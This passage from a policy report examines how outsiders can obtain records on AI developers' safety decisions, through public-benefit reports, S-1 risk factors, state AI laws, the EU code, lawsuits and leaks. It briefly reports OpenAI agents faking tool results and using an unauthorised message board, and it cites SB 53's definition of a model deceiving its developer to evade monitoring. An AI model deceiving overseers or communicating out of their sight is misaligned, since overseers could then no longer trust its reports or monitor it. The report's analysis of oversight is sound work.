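| Effect of a share offering | Current rights of the nonprofit | Confirmation that these rights will survive |
| Independence of directors | Altman is the only manager on the board | A list of independent directors and the test for choosing them |

OpenAI could answer some of these questions in a sentence, but questions about its stop-and-assist commitment would take more work. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter describes the typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

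OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious competitor may soon matter. Not For Private Gain notes that Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If OpenAI is that close, a competitor may be too. To keep the promise, OpenAI would need someone to assess its competitors, a test of whether they take safety seriously, and a plan for helping them. Internal memos on these subjects would be good evidence that the company still takes the promise seriously. If no such memos exist, OpenAI probably isn't preparing to keep it.

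All eight topics concern who controls OpenAI and how, which suits Not For Private Gain's purpose of checking compliance with the restructuring agreements. But OpenAI could answer every question well and still leave readers unsure whether its products benefit humanity. To address that question, the report would also need evidence of how the products affect users and everyone else.

### Anthropic's S-1 as a risk disclosure

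Anthropic's longest public account of its risks is in its S-1 of 26 October 2026, which it wrote for prospective investors. The filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Jarvis (2026) in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Chakravorti puts the length of these disclosures at 69,800 words, about 30 per cent of the filing.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It describes how people could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also warns that models acting on their own can produce unintended results, citing recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose", the filing's term for developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit. Anthropic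 tells investors it cannot assure them that it will achieve this purpose.

Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's S-1 is. Hindustan Times called it one of the wildest prospectuses of the decade. After a close reading, thezvi concluded that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both judgements may be fair, since few companies warn investors about human extinction, but Anthropic has said more alarming things elsewhere.

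An assessor would probably learn more by comparing the S-1 with Anthropic's other documents. In its August risk report, the company said it would keep an unpopular data retention rule even though it endangered its business. If the S-1 makes the company seem less willing to make such sacrifices to investors reading it, board papers from those months could show which document better reflects its plans.

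thezvi also reads the S-1 as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, the core of the business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Yet the plan could depend on a development that Anthropic's safety policy treats as a reason for more scrutiny, since a doubling of the pace of AI progress can trigger a full external review. Anthropic's next public-benefit report would be a good place to explain how the board intends to handle this.

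#### What the risk factors leave out

Chakravorti mainly criticises Anthropic for counting harm to the public only where it might become a cost to the company. He compared the prospectus with his own register of 103 AI risks. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, where people lose abilities they no longer practise.

Some of his examples are weak grounds for criticising Anthropic. They include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content, neither of which involved Anthropic's products. The point about deskilling is stronger because Anthropic sells its models largely on productivity. If customers' staff lose the skill to check a model's work, the gains could be smaller than they look, which matters to investors as well as workers.

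Chakravorti wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Anthropic could include much of this information in its existing benefit report. But it would need evidence from customers, because a developer can't easily see how carefully a hospital or bank checks a model's answers.

#### Why companies publish more warnings than evidence

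US securities law largely explains the S-1's balance between risk warnings and safety results. A company must describe the important risks of buying its shares, and investors can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omission. Investors will struggle to claim that Anthropic misled them about a safeguard failure if the company warned that its safeguards might fail. But if it reports that a safeguard stopped 58 of 60 attacks, it has to defend the number, the test conditions and the overall impression they give.

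SEC staff often ask companies to remove reassuring language from their risk factors because it weakens the warnings. A company can put evidence of good risk management elsewhere in the prospectus, but each claim creates legal exposure. Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti reports. The SEC does not check the claims for investors, and the S-1's cover page states that no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy.

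The law gives companies one reason to report facts, because describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened can mislead investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Alphabet over a security flaw in its social network Google+. An assessor can check a prospectus for this by listing every event that "could" or "may" occur and comparing the list with incident logs from before the filing date. Anthropic's reference to its recent cybersecurity incidents at least partly passes this check.

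#### What regular filings add

Anthropic planned to list its shares in November 2026. Listed companies file quarterly and annual reports, so readers can compare the risk factors from one report to the next and ask why a warning appeared, changed or disappeared. Anthropic's annual report for 2026 should arrive by about the end of March 2027, a few weeks after its next risk report is due. The two documents will describe many of the same models, one for investors and one for people worried about safety, and the close dates will make any differences easier to interpret.

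The accounts will also show how much caution the company can afford. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, cites Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November, which gives an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A delay that cost 4 per cent of that revenue without reducing costs would have roughly doubled the loss. Anthropic's large cash reserves make such a loss easier to bear, but it would still matter to directors who had promised investors a profit.

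Listed companies must also announce certain major events within four business days, including cybersecurity incidents they judge material. The cybersecurity rule concerns a company's own systems and information, so it might not require a company to announce that its model attacked someone else's systems.

A share offering can also temporarily reduce disclosure. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about the S-1, citing quiet-period rules that restrict what companies may say during an offering.

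### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

OpenAI's nonprofit files a Form 990 with the US tax authority each year. The form is public and includes the organisation's mission, so outsiders can compare the wording from year to year. The mission in the 2023 statement was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form covering 2024, which became public in November 2025, the mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

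Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who wrote the Mint commentary, spotted the change and considers it a sign that OpenAI puts profit above safety. *OpenAI Report Card* also counts it against the company. OpenAI says the wording evolved while the goal stayed the same, according to Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*.

The change looks less remarkable alongside the full series of filings. Dagens reports that OpenAI changed its mission wording six times over nine filings. If that count is right, the wording changed in six of the eight intervals between filings, so OpenAI changed it more often than it kept it.

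Documents from the same period also weaken Ebrahim's conclusion. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups 'Benefiting Humanity'* (December 2023) quoted OpenAI's purpose, which was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The Charter had used similar words since 2018. OpenAI therefore seems to have brought its tax form into line with a mission statement it already used in public. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) uses this wording for the mission and covers safety under a separate heading.

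The directors' duties also changed, but in the opposite direction. A few weeks before the form became public, OpenAI accepted the MOU's mission-only rule for safety decisions, which is a much stronger commitment than the adverb on the tax form. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, says the company kept its promise to leave the nonprofit's mission unchanged in the restructuring.

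OpenAI also deleted the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This deletion is more informative because it matches a real change in the company's finances, as investors in the new PBC can hold stock with no cap on their returns. To learn why "safely" disappeared, an assessor would need the earlier drafts of the form and the emails about them, which could show whether someone proposed the deletion because the word created legal risk.

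Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. The wording matters because a company whose mission was to build AGI would have no reason to stop and assist a competitor.

The figures in these forms are similarly limited. OpenAI's nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018 but $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI created its for-profit business, according to WTOP News. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warns that such forms are a poor way to tell whether OpenAI pursues its charitable mission. People use them to check whether the money goes to charity, but he thinks it matters just as much whether the product serves humanity as OpenAI envisioned.

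### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In 2023 xAI organised as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law blocks most outsiders from suing over such a purpose. Gizmodo explains that only a director or a large shareholder can bring a claim, through a special proceeding. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so the 2023 registration doesn't establish its present status. Current Nevada filings and SpaceX's filings as a listed company would be better evidence.

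Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Meta is too, so neither company owes stockholders a statement under section 366. A corporate motto creates little obligation by itself. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* notes that Google's "Don't Be Evil," featured in its 2004 prospectus, was not legally binding.

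Lévesque compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately put financial interest first whenever it is in tension with their mission. The financial pressure is real, but this conclusion is too sweeping. OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results. Anthropic lost customers because of a data rule it imposed, though it relaxed the rule within three months. Outsiders can't count how often the companies put financial interest first, because they see only the conflicts that became news.

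### What a useful public-benefit report would contain

A board could make its next report much more convincing by publishing the measures it will use before the reporting period begins. For example, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour by its agents, so it could promise now to report how many alerts met that target in 2027. If it later changed the measure, it should report results on both the old and new versions for a year. Anthropic already sets goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, so it could use those grades as the factual part of its statement.

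Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell University, told La Nación that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Measures alone would not show what a company does then, so the report should also list the main conflicts between mission and revenue during the period. Each entry should give the date, the options, the estimated cost, the person or body that decided, and what happened afterwards.

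In the invented pathogen filter example, a short entry would link the late start of account monitoring to the access date promised to a large customer. It would also include how much revenue depended on the promise, whether the board knew, and whether anyone misused the model during the three weeks without monitoring. A system card or prospectus would not normally contain all of these facts.

Directors would reasonably object that a candid entry could help someone suing the company and that an exact revenue figure could help a competitor. The company could give costs in broad ranges and delay sensitive entries by a year. It could also let an outside assessor choose several decisions at random from the board's papers and check whether the report had left out any conflicts. OpenAI's report for the year to October 2026 should list at least the restart of cyber tests on 7 July and the shelving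 of GPT-6.1 Astra, and it would not be credible if it listed no conflicts.

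## Records that laws, courts and employees bring out

A public-benefit report contains only what the company chooses to put in it. Laws, lawsuits and employees can bring out records that a company would rather keep private, but each brings out only certain kinds.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but the state sets no limit of its own on how dangerous a model may be.

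The act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so until then outsiders could be judging a release by rules that the company has already replaced.

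When a large developer releases a model, the law requires it to publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report, so the law made an existing practice compulsory, but it does not require developers to publish the underlying test records. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. In the invented example, the system card described account monitoring as a further protection three weeks before the monitoring began, and the executive who approved the delay would struggle to defend that statement as reasonable.

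Other records go only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

That term is narrow and covers four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known harm on the required scale, so OpenAI probably had to report it to California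 only if it was of the fourth kind. It arguably was, because agents faked some tool results during a test designed to elicit cyberattacks, not deception. But the faked results were small experiments, and a court might not find that they increased the risk.

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised totals. That report may contain little more than counts, because so few companies train models of this size that any useful detail about an incident might identify the developer.

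The act is stricter about what developers redact from the documents they publish. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. These grounds are narrower than those in Anthropic's own policy. A developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted text for five years, so investigators can still ask for it during that time.

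New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under it, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law is close to California's, but some differences in wording could matter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's office must also agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the three-month one.

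New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning facts that would establish a reasonable belief that it did. California's reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue that staff saw the evidence without understanding it. At OpenAI, a team saw agents using an unauthorised message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. Those observations might not have met either state's definition of an incident, but they show how the starting point could be disputed.

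Illinois passed the third such law, SB 315, in July 2026. It follows the same template as the other two but also requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with the act's framework requirements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

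The audit should reach further into the company than any other duty in the three laws. An earlier version of the text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that auditors read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must explain any material deviation from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It also sends the redacted report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, so officials may know less than the company-paid auditor.

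All three states may let developers meet incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. New York would still require a copy of each federal report. California's act has no such requirement, so a switch to federal reporting could leave the state without records it now receives.

### The EU code and the Commission's questions

The EU asks for much fuller records. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the European Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the EU's AI Act, which the code helps signatories follow.

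Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Only national security law can justify redactions. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold, and how the company decided to proceed. It must also include all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, describe how testers obtained them, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office can ask for more samples.

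In the invented example, a Model Report that met these terms would have to disclose that engineers had retrained the filter on the testers' own conversations. It might still omit the promise to a large customer, since an executive could describe how the company decided without mentioning every pressure on the decision. But signatories must also keep track of their key decisions so that they can show the office evidence on request. They don't have to collect the evidence in advance, so a company with scattered records may discover gaps only when the office asks.

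The code's incident rules come closer to covering events such as the Hugging Face attack. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a report under this rule would have been due by 25 July. California's 15-day rule, if it applied, would have set the deadline at 4 August. EU reports must also cover the chain of events, the root cause and any related patterns found in monitoring, such as data on near misses, while the state laws require a short statement of what happened.

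The public has much less right to see this material. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore hold the best set of safety records outside the companies, while European readers see less than they would under California's law.

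Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to investigate and fine these providers. Its powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to models and requiring corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* ("The European Union wants to tighten supervision of artificial intelligence"). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) puts the number that received copyright questions at more than 30.

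Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients in an interview reported by Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) ("AI attacks"). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says the safety questions cover protection against theft by people or AI systems, monitoring after release, outside evaluators' access and what developers do about the evaluators' recommendations. The question about recommendations is especially useful because a developer can publicise an outside test and then ignore the evaluators' advice.

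Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to Mondaq. The answers are not public. Virkkunen also said that the Commission had left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them, Nemko Digital reports. The formal requests are therefore an incomplete record of what the Commission has asked the industry.

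The table lists the main reporting duties. "No" in the last column means the law gives the public no right to the record, though a developer or official may still choose to publish some of it.

| Source of duty | Record | Recipient | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework | Everyone | Continuously; material changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
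| California | Transparency report | Everyone | By the model's release | Yes, with redactions |
| California | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No |
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | No; anonymised annual totals from 2027 |
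| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No; anonymised annual totals from 2028 |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | No; anonymised annual totals from 2029 |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Independent audit | Developer, then both state bodies in redacted form | Yearly; publication within 30 days of receipt | Summary and redacted report |
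| EU code | Model Report | AI Office | By market release; up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report | A summary, if necessary |
| EU code | Serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| EU AI Act | Answers to information requests | European Commission | By the date in the request | No |

Officials who receive summaries depend on the developer's judgement of what mattered. California's office could read every internal-use summary on time and still not learn that an on-call team had advised against stopping a test, because that advice was not a risk assessment. The EU's random samples partly solve this because the company doesn't choose them, but they cover tests, not the meetings where staff discussed the tests.

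### A reason to promise less

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. These sums are small for the leading companies. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1 million every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for those nine months alone would be about $1 billion.

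Even a small fine comes with a public finding that the company broke a safety promise, which gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer that publishes "we monitor every internal agent that uses tools" breaks the law if it misses one. It would run hardly any risk of that if it published "we apply monitoring as appropriate" instead, even if it monitored fewer agents. The act requires a framework to cover ten subjects but largely leaves the company to decide how strict to be on each. Illinois's audits could strengthen the incentive to promise less, since an auditor will report deviations from whatever the developer promised.

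Other parts of the laws have the opposite effect. A company that weakens its framework must publish a justification, which critics can quote. New York's requirement for detail should make very vague language harder to defend. Moving a promise to another document also doesn't exempt it from the rule against misleading statements, because the rule covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

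#### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, its first launch at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore the law.

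OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It had acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for long periods without help. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its Safety Advisory Group's assessment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding or penalty over the release is publicly known.

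Internal records could largely settle this. Drafts of the framework from early 2025 might show that its writers had autonomy in mind. The advisory group's notes would show when OpenAI first relied on that interpretation. If staff adopted it months before they tested the model, OpenAI's account would be much stronger than if it first appeared in a draft of the system card. The date might also matter legally, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework.

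#### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, three months after the dispute began, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties in California and the EU. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond those duties. Anthropic had divided its policies similarly in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

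OpenAI has a legitimate reason to have two documents. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm is thousands of casualties, while SB 53's is 50. A model that could contribute to 500 deaths might fall below OpenAI's threshold but above California's, so OpenAI needed a document that covered smaller disasters. The law also requires developers to address matters, such as incident response, that a procedure for testing models need not cover in full.

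The division may also reduce what the state can enforce. OpenAI can argue that only the Frontier Governance Framework is its framework under SB 53, and that breaching the Preparedness Framework now violates only a voluntary policy. The attorney general could reply that the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Preparedness Framework well. No court is known to have decided the point. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the new document because of the GPT-5.3-Codex claim, since the EU's enforcement powers were also about to take effect. Emails between OpenAI's policy staff and lawyers might show why the company wrote the document, but it could withhold many of them as legal advice.

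An assessor can test the effect by comparing the two documents and listing every promise that appears only in the voluntary one. OpenAI could break those promises with the least legal risk. If the list grows with each revision, the law is probably discouraging firm commitments.

### What lawsuits bring out

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that reporting laws don't require it to disclose. In US civil cases, each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. In federal court, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the effort of obtaining it must be proportionate to the case. Internal test memos, chat messages and launch schedules can all qualify.

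Most of this material never becomes public. A company usually obtains a protective order that lets the other side's lawyers read confidential documents but not publish them. The order may also require them to return or destroy their copies when the case ends. A document normally enters the public record only when a party files it with the court or shows it at trial, so if a case settles early, the public may see almost none of the documents, even if the lawyers received a million pages.

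A company can ask the judge to seal what the parties file. Federal courts in California require "compelling reasons" to seal documents that accompany a motion closely tied to the merits. To seal documents filed in a routine discovery dispute, a party need only show good cause. A damaging email is therefore more likely to become public if a party files it to support an argument about who should win than if it is filed in a discovery dispute.

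Even from opposing lawyers, a company may withhold privileged records, which are confidential communications with its own lawyers that seek or give legal advice. It can usually also withhold material it prepared because it expected a lawsuit. Sending an existing test memo to a lawyer doesn't make the memo privileged, and witnesses must still answer questions about facts they know. A party that withholds documents generally has to describe them in a log so that the other side can challenge its claims.

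The distinction matters for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI's outside experts were assisting its lawyers. Courts don't always protect such work. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report that its lawyers had commissioned after a data breach. The judge's reason was that the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to understand the attack, though a court could still protect the parts of the experts' work done only for the lawyers. California's suit over the attack may test whether the experts' work is protected.

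#### The exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*

The lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* has revealed much about OpenAI, a private company. Ilya Sutskever's testimony about the memo that preceded Sam Altman's dismissal became public in a court filing months before the trial. In January 2026 the court unsealed a large set of exhibits from the argument over whether the case should go to a jury. They included passages from the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who wrote in 2017 about the company's structure and about Musk.

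Musk's lawyers quoted the diary to argue that OpenAI's leaders had planned to abandon the nonprofit while reassuring him. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted it selectively, and published more of the surrounding text. A lawsuit gives readers some protection against selective quotation that a leak does not, because each side has a reason to correct the other's omissions. But this works only when an omission hurts one side, and neither would have much reason to file a document that embarrassed both.

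The claims also determined what the exhibits covered. At trial, Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Emails about money, control and the founders' promises were therefore central, while the results of a biological weapons test would have been irrelevant to most of the case. As a result, the exhibits contain far more about OpenAI in 2017 than about its safety decisions in 2026. Witnesses did discuss the Safety and Security Committee's requests to delay releases, but because the nonprofit's control over the business was in dispute, not because the court was reviewing the releases.

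OpenAI won the case in May 2026. An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, the court did not establish whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The verdict is therefore not an approval of OpenAI's conduct, and it does not prove the lawyers' accusations. The emails and testimony are still useful to assessors.

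### Stockholders and federal investigators

Delaware law lets stockholders inspect a corporation's books for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, if they can show a credible basis for their suspicion. They do not have to sue over the suspected conduct first, and they need only one share. Once a developer lists its shares, a critic could therefore qualify at little cost, whereas a suit over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty requires a holding worth up to $2 million at a listed company.

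Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Before then, courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when formal papers could not answer a stockholder's question. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this in a 2019 case against the software company Palantir. The amended law limits most inspections to a list of formal records, including board and committee minutes, material that directors received in connection with an action they took, and questionnaires about directors' independence. To get other records, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential. If a company has no minutes or similar papers, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent.

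The change makes records of directors' formal decisions easier for stockholders to obtain than other records. They should be able to get a briefing pack for a vote on a dangerous model. But in the invented example, the board committee only received an update and took no action, so the company could argue that the slide calling the safeguards adequate fell outside the list. The email in which the executive delayed monitoring would be even harder to obtain. A board that wanted to keep a subject from stockholders could receive frequent updates on it without ever holding a vote.

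OpenAI's structure creates another gap, because its stockholders own shares in the public benefit corporation, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, which has no stockholders. Stockholders could ask for copies of committee papers that had reached the corporation's board, but Delaware's inspection right doesn't extend to the nonprofit's files. Any stockholder who obtains records will probably have to accept confidentiality terms, so the public may learn of the records only if a lawsuit follows.

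Federal agencies can demand documents without owning shares or filing a lawsuit. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sent OpenAI a 20-page demand. The FTC asked about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people, among other subjects. The questions became public because the Washington Post obtained the document. The law requires the FTC to keep most of what it collects this way confidential, and outsiders usually see results only if it brings a case, reaches a settlement or publishes a report.

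The FTC has published one such report on AI developers' contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships. A year later its staff described the kinds of rights that cloud companies had obtained, including consultation rights, forms of exclusivity and commitments to spend investment money on the investor's computing services, but left out most confidential specifics. Anthropic's registration statement later gave the public much more detail, but a prospectus covers only one company, and the FTC had seen the contracts of several together.

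An agency's legal powers determine what it asks. The FTC can ask whether a company misled customers or harmed competition. It has less reason to ask whether an advisory group was right to call a safeguard sufficient, unless the company made a public claim about it. Officials may therefore end an investigation without having looked at the company's safety decisions, so the lack of a case doesn't mean they approved those decisions.

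### Employees and leaks

Employees can reveal that a record exists when officials do not know to request it. OpenAI discouraged former staff from doing so for years. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to disclose that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to give up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

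Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions with his signature on them. Signing a long corporate document doesn't prove that he had read every clause, but his signature gave outsiders grounds to question his statement. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where both sides had made that promise.

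OpenAI withdrew the terms only after someone leaked them. The terms leave a gap in the public record of its earlier years, because an assessor can't tell which former employees had nothing to report and which kept quiet to protect their shares. In July 2024 whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements could discourage staff from reporting to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make these reports.

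SB 53 now specifically protects some of a developer's employees if they reasonably believe that it has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting this or retaliate against them for doing so. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

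The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the invented example, it would cover the testers but probably not the salesperson who promised a customer early access. The salesperson would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations but not every safety concern. SB 53 does not protect anyone who takes a document to a journalist. Illinois's law is similar, according to Morrison Foerster, while New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

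Large developers in California must also run an internal channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. An employee who uses it receives monthly updates. Directors and officers see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them. This creates a dated record of a warning and the company's response. Outsiders can't obtain an employee's report to the state through a public records request, but the attorney general must produce anonymised annual totals of these reports from 2027.

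The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide, and it would protect reports about serious security flaws and dangers even where no law had been broken. SB 53's special protection excludes contractors, which is a significant gap because they often test models and review harmful content.

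Leaks bypass these channels and can contain admissions that companies rarely make in official documents. In July 2025 Wired reported on a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He acknowledged that the money would probably enrich dictators and explained why he thought Anthropic needed it anyway.

People who leak documents select them, and may want to expose a danger, win an internal argument or harm a rival. They rarely include the reply that makes a message look less alarming. The risk of being caught also affects which documents get out. An employee can leak a message sent to hundreds of colleagues with little fear of being identified, but everyone who received a memo sent to three people would be an obvious suspect. Leaks therefore probably overrepresent company-wide messages, which executives write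 knowing that they may leak, and underrepresent the small-group discussions in which people decide whether to release a model.

Collections of documents have a similar bias but are easier to check. *The OpenAI Files*, which the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published in June 2025, brought together company documents, press reports and former employees' statements about OpenAI's governance. Most of the material was already public, but the collection was useful because it put promises next to later events and linked to the sources. Both groups were critics of OpenAI, so the individual documents are more likely to be accurate than the selection is to be balanced.

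Some documents get out because nobody protected them. In March 2026 Fortune found that Anthropic had left thousands of unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, in a publicly searchable store. No insider chose these files to make a point, which removes one source of bias. But they came from the system Anthropic used for its website, so they showed how the company planned to describe the model to the public rather than what its testers had written about it.

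## What outside assessors can see and what they should ask for

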